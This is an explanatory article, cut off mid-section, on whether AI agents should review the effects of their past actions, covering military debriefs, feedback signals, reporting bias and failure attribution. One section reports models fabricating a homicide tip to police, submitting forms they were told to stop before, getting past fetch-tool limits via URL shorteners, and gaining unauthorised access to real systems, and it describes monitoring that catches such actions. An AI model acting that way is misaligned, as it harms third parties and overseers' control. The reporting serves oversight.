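# Should AI agents review the consequences of their past actions?

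## What an after-action review is, and what it means for an AI agent

An after-action review is a structured discussion, held soon after an event, in which the people who took part compare what they intended with what happened, work out why the two differed, and decide what to do next time. The United States Army developed the method in the 1970s for training exercises. Hospitals, aviation, fire services and businesses have since adopted it, often calling it a "debrief".

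The same idea now matters for artificial intelligence, because language models book travel, buy goods, edit files and send messages for their users as well as answering questions. Such a system usually stops work before the effects of its actions appear. Whether it should check them later depends partly on what a review involves and partly on what in the system could learn from one.

### The Army's method

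Before the 1970s, Army units received feedback through a "performance critique", which Morrison and Meliza (1999) describe in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, a history written for the Army's research institute. Umpires decided the outcome of a mock assault by weighing the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on their errors. The soldiers often doubted the verdict and resented the lecture.

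Two influences helped to replace the critique. One was the military historian S. L. A. Marshall, who during the Second World War gathered soldiers immediately after a fight and led them through it together, question by question. The other was equipment such as SCOPES, which the institute fielded in 1973. It put a telescope on every rifle and a number on every helmet. To "hit" an opponent, a soldier read the number, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. This gave trainers a record of who had shot whom, so they no longer had to rely on an umpire's impression. In early trials of such systems, soldiers met of their own accord to work out what had happened.

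The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides a review into four parts:

1. The group goes over what was supposed to happen, using the commander's intent, the training objectives and the orders.
2. It establishes what did happen, from as many viewpoints as possible, including that of the opposing force.
3. It decides what was right or wrong, measured against the intent and the standards for the task.
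4. It settles how to do the task differently next time, and who is responsible for making each change.

Morrison and Meliza ask "why did it happen?" as a separate step, after establishing the facts and before choosing a remedy. In their fictional example, an armoured platoon fails to give covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. If the discussion had stopped at the first platoon's failure to fire, it would have led to little more than a reprimand. Instead, the review finds that the plan had implied a covering position for the first platoon and that the platoon reached it late, so the company can look for better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement.

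The method avoids blame because a review depends on candid accounts, and people who expect punishment give worse ones. Research on performance appraisal supports this. Raters are less accurate when they know their ratings will affect personnel decisions, and the people they rate become defensive and share less. The leader of the discussion, often a trainer from outside the unit, therefore asks open questions and lets the participants draw the conclusions. The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action* describes how experts at the Army's National Training Center in California instead analyzed a unit's mistakes and left it with a checklist. Soldiers might then know what to do on the next mission but not why, and they coped badly when the situation changed.

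The U.S. Army expects units to act on a review after the discussion ends. The last chapter of its current manual covers this follow-up: immediate retraining, revised operating procedures, and lessons shared with other units, as summarised in the Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025). The Systems Thinker reports that the Army counts a lesson as learned only once it has shaped behaviour and results have confirmed it.

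### Does it help people?

Debriefs improve performance on average, and by a fair amount. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people and teams. Performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without one (d = 0.67). They describe this as a 25% improvement, which corresponds to a shift in rank, not a 25% increase in output. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed performer does better than about 75% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. Without three studies that reported extremely large effects, the average falls to 0.54, which is still a good improvement for a session that lasted about 18 minutes.

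*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covers a larger set of 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and reports an overall d of 0.79. This estimate combines task performance with other training results, such as attitudes and knowledge, so the higher figure does not show that reviews have become more effective.

The two analyses agree that alignment matters, meaning that a review meant to improve a team should involve the team and look at what the team did, but they agree less on other points.

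- On records, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with video or similar aids (0.66) and those without (0.62). Keiser and Arthur found that objective records of the event helped consistently.
- On leadership, the earlier analysis put debriefs with a facilitator at 0.75 and those without at 0.25, but only two samples lacked one. In the later analysis, reviews that teams led themselves did best. Individuals, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for the child welfare profession, gained more when an expert in the subject led.
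- On structure, Keiser and Arthur found that a tightly scripted review beat a loose one in the military but not in healthcare.

Much of this evidence comes from studies that did not assign people to groups at random, and most of it comes from training. Only six of the 46 samples in the earlier analysis concerned real work, where the effect was somewhat smaller (0.56). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if the participants took an active part, the purpose was improvement, the discussion dealt with specific events, and the information came from more than one source. Reflecting alone on a diary fails the last condition, so these results do not support solitary reflection, whether by people or by AI agents.

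### What a deployed agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally freeze the weights when they put a model into service, so using the model does not change it.

The model becomes an agent when developers connect it to a harness, the software that runs its tools, supplies its input and manages any memory. The harness assembles a context, which contains standing instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with an action, such as a search or a payment. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the task ends, and the whole run is called a session. An agent is deployed when it does real work for users rather than being trained or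 tested.

In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) express the cycle as a formula. At each step the agent draws its next action a from a probability distribution π(a | I, o, m), where I is the fixed instructions, o is what the agent has just observed, and m is what the harness has retrieved from memory. The weights determine π, so if they do not change and m is empty, nothing from last week's work can influence today's action.

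Engineers regularly run into this limitation, which can lead an agent to repeat the same mistake in every session. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that when agents work in separate sessions, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, repeats the company's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

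The trace, which is the stored record of what the agent saw, wrote and did, usually survives a session. It differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its work by telling the user that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In a test, the examiner can check the database when the trial ends. In deployment, the outcome keeps developing and includes effects that the agent never observed. For example, the reservation may exist tonight and lapse on Thursday.

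### Where a lesson can be kept

A lesson here means a short rule or warning drawn from past traces for use in later tasks. It can stay in the current context, where it helps for the rest of the session. It can go into a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model's weights that the harness reads in later sessions. Or developers can retrain the model so that the lesson changes the weights.

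The CLE Team give a rule that covers these cases in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through sequences of related professional assignments:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for what the harness retains between sessions, mainly the memory store. The experience e consists of traces and any feedback, and n counts the updates. U is the procedure that uses the experience to update θ and s. With frozen weights the rule reduces to U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all lasting change happens in s. The CLE Team tested all 17 of their combinations of model and harness with frozen weights.

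| Where the lesson sits | What changes | How long it lasts | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | neither θ nor s | until the session ends | by reading the trace |
| Memory store | s | until someone or something edits it | by reading the store |
| Weights | θ | until further training alters it | mainly by testing the model's behaviour |

Reflexion, a 2023 technique in which a model writes a note on a failed attempt before trying again, does not change θ. Neither does Anthropic's "dreaming", which reorganises an agent's memory between sessions. Training on records of live use changes θ. Online learning means updating an agent while it remains in service, and the updates may change θ, s or both.

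Each place to store a lesson has a weakness. The context disappears. Changes to weights can damage abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers identified in neural networks in 1989. Material in the harness is easier to inspect and undo, but it can outlive its purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, and how the company's engineers changed the harness to compensate. It warns that such fixes go stale as models improve. A lesson about one model's habits may be useless or harmful to its successor.

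How far a lesson is from the raw record also matters. Luo and colleagues distinguish storing whole traces, reflecting on a single trace to produce a critique or correction, and comparing many similar traces to extract a general rule. The general rule is shorter and applies more widely, but it leaves out most of the detail a later reader would need to check whether it was right.

### Three decisions inside one question

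The question "Should AI agents review the consequences of their past actions?" combines three decisions that an organisation can make separately: whether a review takes place, who conducts it, and whether its result automatically changes the agent.

A travel company with a booking agent could arrange reviews in several ways. Its engineers might read a sample of the agent's traces every week, check them against cancellations and complaints, and rewrite the agent's instructions by hand. The agent then has no part in the review, and nothing changes without a human decision. The company might instead let the agent write a lesson at the end of each session into a store that the next session loads, in which case the agent does everything and the change is automatic. Or the agent might draft lessons for an employee to accept or reject. An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to the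 others. For instance, a company that fears a bad lesson will spread has reason to control what enters the store, but it can still check traces against cancellations.

The Army keeps these decisions apart too. Participants draw the conclusions, a facilitator guides them, and the group names the person responsible for each change. But the comparison with soldiers is imperfect. Soldiers can remember a lesson that nobody writes down, whereas an agent with frozen weights and no memory store will have lost it by the next session. A squad's bad lesson mainly affects that squad at first, while an entry in a shared memory store or a change to the weights can reach every copy of an agent at once. And when an agent rereads its own trace with no outside information, the exercise is closer to private reflection than to a debrief.

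### The stages of the loop

Suppose the booking agent reserves a hotel room, reports success and ends its session. Two days later the hotel cancels the room because the card payment failed. A complete review of this case has six stages.

1. Observe. Someone or something must notice the cancellation and connect it to the right session. The agent has stopped running, and the hotel's message may go only to the traveller.
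2. Attribute. The agent may have entered the wrong billing address, or the bank may have refused a correct payment. Only the former is the agent's error, although a more careful agent might have guarded against both.
3. Reflect. The reviewer, whether a model or a person, writes an account of what went wrong and draws a lesson from it, perhaps "confirm that the payment has cleared before reporting a booking as complete".
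4. Store. The lesson goes into the memory store or into material for retraining, with or without details about the traveller.
5. Reuse. In a later booking the harness has to retrieve the lesson, and the model has to apply it where it fits and ignore it where it does not, as with a hotel that takes payment on arrival.
6. Approve. Someone with authority decides whether the lesson may influence the agent's work, and can withdraw it later.

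Approval is last in this list because it governs all the rest, but it can happen earlier in the process. Checking lessons before storing them reduces the risk from a faulty one but slows learning. If a company instead lets lessons take effect at once and audits them afterwards, it accepts that some bookings will go ahead under a bad rule before anyone has read it.

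## What a deployed agent can find out about the effects of its actions

A review can only use consequences that someone or something has detected. As with the cancelled hotel room, early signals mostly show whether an action went through. Signals about its effects come later, through other channels, and often from people who do not know an agent was involved.

### Signals from near and far

An agent or its operator, the organisation that runs it, can learn about the effects of an action from eight kinds of signal. They are listed here from the closest to the action to the most distant, with rough delays, which vary by job.

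| Signal | Who produces it | Usual delay | Noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output and error messages | the software the agent called | under a second to minutes | "success" for requests that fail later; errors that a retry would clear | everything after the call returns |
| Automated tests | a machine, running checks that developers or the agent wrote | seconds to hours | tests that fail at random or check the wrong thing | any requirement without a test |
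| The user's next message | the user | seconds to days, or never | politeness, changes of mind, changes of topic | faults the user has not noticed |
| Edits and reversals | the user or a colleague | minutes to weeks | changes of taste or plan | errors in work that nobody reopens |
| Outcome verdict | a customer, a reviewer or a later check | minutes to weeks | hasty approval | which step failed, and what would have worked |
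| Correction | an expert or supervisor | hours to weeks | experts who disagree or err | tasks nobody reviews; other acceptable answers |
| Later business events | customers and staff, acting for their own reasons | days to months | refunds and reversals with other causes | harm that customers put up with |
| Effects on third parties | people outside the transaction | any time, or never | no clear link to an agent | most of what happens to them |

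Tool output is the most plentiful signal, because the agent receives some after almost every action. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents on live use, lists the forms it takes. An agent that types commands into a terminal sees the printed output and an exit code, a number that shows whether the program finished normally. An agent that operates a graphical screen sees how the screen changed, and one that calls an outside service gets back a value or an error trace. Errors are often specific enough to act on at once, but apparent success is harder to interpret. For example, a payment service may return "accepted" when it has only queued the charge. An agent that takes this as final will report a successful booking, even if the bank refuses the charge an hour later.

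Automated tests compare a result with conditions that someone wrote beforehand. They suit programming, where an agent can run hundreds in minutes and see which ones fail. But they cover only what their author thought of. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both, and the tests will then pass even though the code is wrong.

The user's next message is usually the first human feedback the agent gets. It can reveal things that no tool could, such as that the traveller wanted the other airport. But right after a task, the user may have seen only the agent's own summary, which could be wrong, so a thank-you is not evidence that the booking is correct.

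*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, points to another signal that offices already produce, which is whether a worker had to edit the agent's draft before sending it. An edit is more useful than a complaint because it includes the replacement text. To learn from it, the operator has to keep the draft and compare it with what the worker sent. Some edits, such as a changed price, correct serious errors, but others, such as a changed greeting, may only reflect taste. A draft may also go unedited only because nobody read it.

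Tablan and colleagues also define two signals that can follow a finished task. An outcome verdict is one bit of information, success or failure. It may come from a customer who confirms that a problem is solved, a later check that passes, or a reviewer who signs off on the work. A correction supplies the right answer from an outside source, such as an expert review, a policy ruling or a resolved support ticket. Verdicts are easier to collect, but a verdict of "failed" on a thirty-step task doesn't show which step went wrong. The agents in this study learned more from corrections, which take up an expert's time.

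Refunds, reopened tickets and reverted code are closer to what an operator cares about, and companies usually record them already. But they are ambiguous. A customer may reopen a ticket to ask something new, and engineers may revert sound code because a release has slipped. Delay also lets mistakes accumulate. If a booking agent with a faulty habit makes 200 bookings a day, it will make 400 more before a cancellation two days later reveals the problem, and 6,000 more if the first evidence is a refund after a month.

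Late events are also hard to connect to the session that caused them. In Wang and colleagues' system, every request carries a session identifier, so the server can assign each reply to the right conversation. A refund comes from a different system and carries an order number instead. The harness therefore has to record the order number with the session identifier when the agent acts, and the operator has to keep that record until the refund arrives, which privacy rules may not allow.

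Third parties are people or businesses that an agent affects but doesn't work for, such as a stranger who receives a misaddressed invoice or a restaurant that holds a table for a party that never comes. They may not know that an agent was responsible, and the operator usually gives them no way to report what happened. A review is least likely to include their experience, even when they bear most of the harm.

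### Reading a reward out of a reply

Wang and colleagues use the term "next-state signal" for the user's reply, tool output or screen change that directly follows an agent's action. The idea is that this signal contains evidence about the action, so ordinary use produces feedback without anyone filling in a rating form.

A second language model acts as a judge. It reads the action and the next state together and votes +1 if the action was good, −1 if bad or 0 if unclear. The system collects several votes and uses the majority as the reward rₜ. For example, the vote should be +1 if a test passes and −1 if the user repeats a question, since the answer probably wasn't useful.

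The judge also checks whether the next state contains a usable correction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user writes, "you should have checked the file first". This shows both that the answer was wrong and what to do differently, so the judge condenses it into a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" yields a reward but no hint. The judge extracts a hint only when it finds a meaningful correction, because extracting one from every reply would produce poor hints that make training unstable. Hints are therefore less common than rewards. The system uses both to retrain the model while it stays in service.

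Repeated voting reduces careless errors by the judge. If each vote were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three votes would be right about 90% of the time. In practice the votes come from the same model reading the same text, so they will tend to make the same errors. Voting also can't correct for a misleading reply. Suppose the traveller reads that the hotel is booked and writes "great, thanks". The judge votes +1, which is a correct reading of the message, but the hotel cancels two days later. Another problem is that the last action of a session has no next state unless the user writes again.

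*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cruder way to obtain a reward, in which a program looks for keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1. The program then measures how similar in meaning the new message is to the user's previous one (1 is the most similar). If the similarity is below 0.2, it treats the message as a change of subject and shrinks the reward, because the message may have nothing to do with the last answer. It then limits the total to between −1 and +1. None of these steps needs an extra call to a language model.

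Such a list would misread some replies. "Could you redo this for my colleague?" signals satisfaction but would count as negative because it contains a negative keyword, and "Thanks, but I needed Thursday" would count as positive because it contains a positive one. Hao and colleagues use the reward only to adjust which of a user's stored preferences the system retrieves, where a single misread message does little damage. They found that moderate disturbances to the reward hardly changed what the system learned about a user. The system completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative that writes reflections, with fewer timeouts and less effort from users. However, the same reward would be a poor basis for deciding whether a payment or a deletion had been right.

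These results depend on users who react reliably. Hao and colleagues tested their method on a language model that played a user with fixed preferences across sessions. Wang and colleagues also simulated users, from different professions, and their agent adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions on average. Tablan and colleagues gave their agents verdicts and corrections that were always right, to separate the value of feedback from the problem of noise. All three experiments show that agents can use such feedback once they have it, but they do not measure how often real users react or how often those reactions are accurate.

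The test in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real conditions in one respect. The agent gets only one live attempt at each task and one response, which consists of a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. The test is designed this way because a user at work judges one delivered result and doesn't score many attempts at the same task, as happens in ordinary training. But here too a program plays the user. It checks the work against a hidden list of criteria and responds every time, which Tan and colleagues call an idealised simplification.

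### When most users say nothing

Real users don't report the results of most tasks, and the reports they do send are unrepresentative because people are more likely to report some results than others. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 100. Users report 30% of the failures but confirm only 5% of the successes, since a traveller whose reservation works has little reason to write. The operator receives 30 reports of failure and 45 of success, so the failure rate among the reports is 40%, four times the true rate of 10%. The other 925 tasks, including 70 failures, produce no report.

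If f is the true failure rate, r the share of failures that users report and c the share of successes they confirm, then

apparent failure rate = fr / (fr + (1 − f)c)

With f = 0.1, r = 0.3 and c = 0.05, the apparent failure rate is 0.03 / 0.075, or 40%, while the true rate is 10%. If the agent has both failures and successes, the two rates match only when r equals c, meaning users are as likely to report a failure as a success.

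An operator could instead count every silent task as a success. That gives 30 failures in 1,000, or 3%, which is less than a third of the true rate. The same reports can therefore give an estimate of 40% or 3%, depending on how the operator treats silence. Hao and colleagues' keyword method tends towards the lower estimate because it treats a user who carries on without objecting as mildly satisfied.

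Trends can also mislead. Suppose users grow tired of complaining and report only 15% of failures, while the agent still fails at 100 tasks in 1,000. The operator now sees 15 bad reports and 45 good ones, so the apparent failure rate drops from 40% to 25%. If the agent adopted a lesson that month, the lesson would seem to have reduced failures.

An operator who knew r and c could calculate f, but this would give only the number of failures, not what kind they were. Suppose 40 of the 100 failures are obvious, such as a wrong date, and users report 60% of those. The other 60 are subtle, such as an unnecessarily high fare, and users report 10%. This gives 24 reports of obvious failures and 6 of subtle ones, the same total of 30 as before. A reviewer who reads these reports will conclude that 80% of the failures are obvious, when 60% are subtle. The agent will then learn to avoid errors like wrong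 dates but will continue to overpay for fares.

One remedy is for the operator to pick 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random and have someone check each of them, rather than rely on volunteers. The check should find about 10 failures. The margin of error is wide, roughly six percentage points either way, but the estimate does not depend on who chose to write in, and overpriced fares will be counted in about their true proportion if the checker can recognise them.

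The operator can also set the harness to check outcomes on a schedule. It could query the hotel's system three days after the booking and again shortly before arrival, which would have caught the cancelled room in time to book another. This works where the outcome is recorded in a system the operator is allowed to query. Checking the reservation would still not reveal that the traveller hated the hotel, or that the hotel turned away another guest to keep the room.

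### A false tip in Philadelphia

An agent's action can have consequences outside the company running it without any signal coming back. On 18 July 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved killings. The model had no information about any killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned it to work on "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of the pages concerned a real homicide.

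Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid it to send an ordinary form. The model wrote, as if it were a witness, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the site contained no description of the perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

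The tip entered the department's records, and the email announcing it went to a spam folder. Nobody at the department read the tip or passed it to investigators. Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun reviewing stored test transcripts in July. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the review started with cybersecurity tests in which models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic then checked other tests, first for equally severe incidents and then for milder cases in which a model had acted on real websites in unintended ways.

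Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown. The company stopped the testing process that day. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and officers then found the tip in their records and the email still in spam. Two days later the department made the case public and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it completed its technical review.

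The agent was being tested rather than deployed, but the website and the homicide were real. None of the more immediate signals would have exposed the problem. The site accepted the form without an error, and no user was waiting for the result who might have objected. The agent's job was to carry out example tasks, and a submitted form looks like a completed task. The police were best placed to recognise a false tip, but they did not see it. If an officer had read it and doubted it, there would have been nobody to reply to because the contact fields were blank, and an investigator could have spent a week on the lead without Anthropic hearing of it.

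The transcript contained the text of the tip from the first night, but not what happened to it afterwards. People could learn only from the department's records that the email had gone to spam and that no investigator had acted on it. To establish the full outcome, they had to combine the company's transcripts with the police inbox, which they could do only after someone at Anthropic had found the transcript and recognised that it mattered.

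Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". That may be right, but the police received a first-person statement with no sign that it was an example. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and its other cases as minimal. Novaknown reasonably objects that the impact was minimal because of a spam filter in Philadelphia. A reviewer who looked only at the outcome would have correctly found no harm, but would have learned nothing from the near miss. A review therefore has to examine what the agent did as well as what happened afterward.

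The same investigation covers other cases. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times the model submitted the form because it expected one more confirmation page. What it saw next would have corrected that belief, but only after the form was submitted. Novaknown, citing press reports, also describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a State Department form. The department processed none of them. The agents submitted one in May and 19 in August, so checking on the first one soon afterward could have prevented the rest. In another case, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Rijo reports that in this case an outsider, the operator of the URL shortener da.gd, did contact Anthropic.

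Anthropic had the traces, but finding a particular kind of event in them was a large task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, by then seven months old. Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

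As Rijo points out, the October report does not say how many incidents it covers, how many transcripts were reviewed or what share of runs was affected, so outsiders cannot work out how often such actions occur. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, and it reports that its new tools blocked every case it described. This kind of monitoring examines an action when the agent attempts it, so it does not depend on reports from the people affected.

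## Working out whether an action caused an outcome

Suppose the operator has matched the hotel's cancellation to the right session. The trace shows what the agent did, and the hotel's records show that the bank refused the charge. Neither record shows whether the hotel would still have cancelled if the agent had acted differently, and the operator needs to know that to say the agent caused the cancellation.

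### One action, two possible outcomes

Let Y be 1 if the traveller has a room on arrival and 0 if not. The effect of an action a, compared with an alternative b, is

effect = E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(b)]

E stands for the average over many bookings of the same kind. "Do" means the agent takes the action in all of them, not only in those where it would have chosen to. If 90% of travellers get their room when the agent always confirms the payment before finishing, and 80% do when it never confirms, the effect of confirming is 10 percentage points.

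Whether an action caused an outcome depends on which alternative it is compared with. Submitting a payment at once may look like a mistake compared with checking the billing address first, but not compared with using an expired card. A reviewer who blames an action therefore has to say what the agent should have done instead.

A single trace shows what happened after the agent confirmed the payment or after it didn't, but not both. Repeating the session next week with the other choice would not reliably show what would have happened the first time, because the bank, the hotel's prices and the model's partly random choices may all have changed.

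Long tasks add the problem of credit assignment, which means dividing responsibility for one outcome among many steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts a small object in a convenient compartment. The action succeeds, but it fills the only space that would have held a larger object.

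An early error can also make later steps look faulty, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls downstream contamination. If a booking agent misreads the date in step 4, its later searches return rooms for the wrong date, even though it runs each search correctly.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an operator wants to know whether confirming payments really raises success from 80% to 90%. The usual formula for the number of bookings needed in each group is

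n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two actions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the operator an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The comparison therefore takes about 196 bookings with the check and 196 without. Detecting a larger difference, 90% against 50%, takes only about 17 of each, while detecting 90% against 89% takes about 14,700 of each.

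Comparing these numbers is only fair if the two groups are alike in other ways. If the agent confirms payments only when a card looks doubtful, the confirmed bookings may fail more often even though confirming helps. The operator can avoid this by having the harness pick at random which bookings get the check. The operator also has to find out how every booking ended, since the failures that users choose to report are a biased sample.

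A single failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks an action is equally likely to be a good kind that fails 10% of the time or a poor kind that fails 20% of the time. After one failure, the probability that it was the poor kind rises from 50% to 67%. A reviewer who judged the action poor after every such failure would be wrong one time in three.

A review of one failure can still establish the order of events, and whether the agent broke an instruction or ignored information it had. Sometimes it can also establish the cause. If the bank's refusal code indicates an address mismatch, and the trace shows that the agent typed 41 instead of 14, the reviewer doesn't need 196 bookings to connect the two. Under the bank's rule, the correct address would have prevented that refusal.

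But the review can't establish how often the action fails, or whether the proposed replacement would work better overall. Waiting for payment to clear might have saved this room but lost several others to faster customers. "Always wait for payment to clear" is a hypothesis until someone tests it on more bookings.

### Judging a decision after the result is known

A reviewer usually knows that the task failed before reading the trace. This knowledge makes the failure seem more predictable than it was (hindsight bias) and makes the agent's decisions seem worse than the same decisions would have seemed if the task had succeeded (outcome bias).

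Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. He told some readers which ending had supposedly occurred, and they rated that ending as more probable than other readers did. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

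In one case from Baron and Hershey's 1988 study of outcome bias, a surgeon decided to perform a risky heart operation, and participants knew everything the surgeon had known, including the chance of death. They rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes had affected their own.

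Language models show some evidence of hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes it among the 30 biases it tests for. A model shows the bias if its estimate moves towards the true value when the prompt reveals that value. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models compared clinical timelines and their judgments shifted with the outcome, as hindsight bias would predict. The 2026 paper's own experiment compares a model's forecasts with its later attempts to reconstruct them, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. The paper reports that asking for several estimates does not correct the models' judgments uniformly.

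These experiments test a model's estimate of how probable an event was. A reviewer has to judge whether a decision was sound, which is closer to what Baron and Hershey asked people to do, so the evidence about models is indirect. A simple precaution is to have the reviewer read the trace up to the decision and record whether the choice was reasonable given what the agent knew, before learning how the task ended. For people at least, this should work better than telling them to disregard the outcome, which did not help Fischhoff's readers. It also guards against leniency when a bad decision happens to do no harm, as when the false murder tip went to a spam folder.

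### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Several benchmarks test whether a model can read the record of a failed task and name the step that caused the failure. The best known is Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 126 are "algorithm-generated" and average 9 steps, while 58 are "hand-crafted" and average 29. For each run, human annotators marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success.

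In the first published results on Who&When, 25.5% of steps were correctly identified in the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% in the hand-crafted ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for recent models. GPT-5.6 Terra identified 52.4% of the steps in algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 identified 39.3% in hand-crafted ones. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.1% of hand-crafted runs. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the 39.3% would be 11 correct answers out of 28, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

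*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison. Its method runs the record through a frozen language model, then uses a small trained network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause, based on the model's internal activations at each step. The table compares the method's accuracy with random guessing and with GPT-5.6 Luna, which examined each record step by step.

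| Benchmark | Runs tested | Random step | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 124 | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 12.6% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 90 | 5.9% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| AFTraj-2K | 163 | 11.5% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

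ReCast's two highest scores come from benchmarks on which Jin and colleagues also trained it, using separate runs for training and testing. For the other four rows, they trained it on a different collection of about 2,500 runs. Luna had no such training but also did much better on Who&When Pro, perhaps partly because of how that benchmark's failures arise. In *Who&When Pro*, the developers created failures 12,326 times by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error, so they know where each failure began. Failures in ordinary use often have no such clear starting point.

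Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes, some evaluations require both the right agent and the exact step, while others score the step alone. But on the failures in Who&When, even the best recent models miss the marked step about half the time or more. If an agent wrote a lesson about the step a model picked, the lesson would often be about the wrong step.

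Some of the missing ability may already exist inside the models. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the step marked as faulty in 47.6% of algorithm-generated runs, while the model's written answers found it in only 14.3%, even with the best prompt. The researchers then identified components of the model that tend to focus on the faulty step and fed their majority choice into the components that produce the answer. This raised the accuracy of the written answers to 30.2%.

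The human labels are uncertain too. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 Who&When runs and considered 14 of the labels doubtful. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in one session, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents had both contributed, as when one told another to click a control that didn't exist and the other clicked something unrelated. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones. A model can therefore score low because it was wrong or because the run had no single right answer.

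### Replaying the task with one step changed

The definition of a decisive error implies a direct test, which is to correct the step and see whether the task then succeeds. Ma and colleagues automated this in DoVer:

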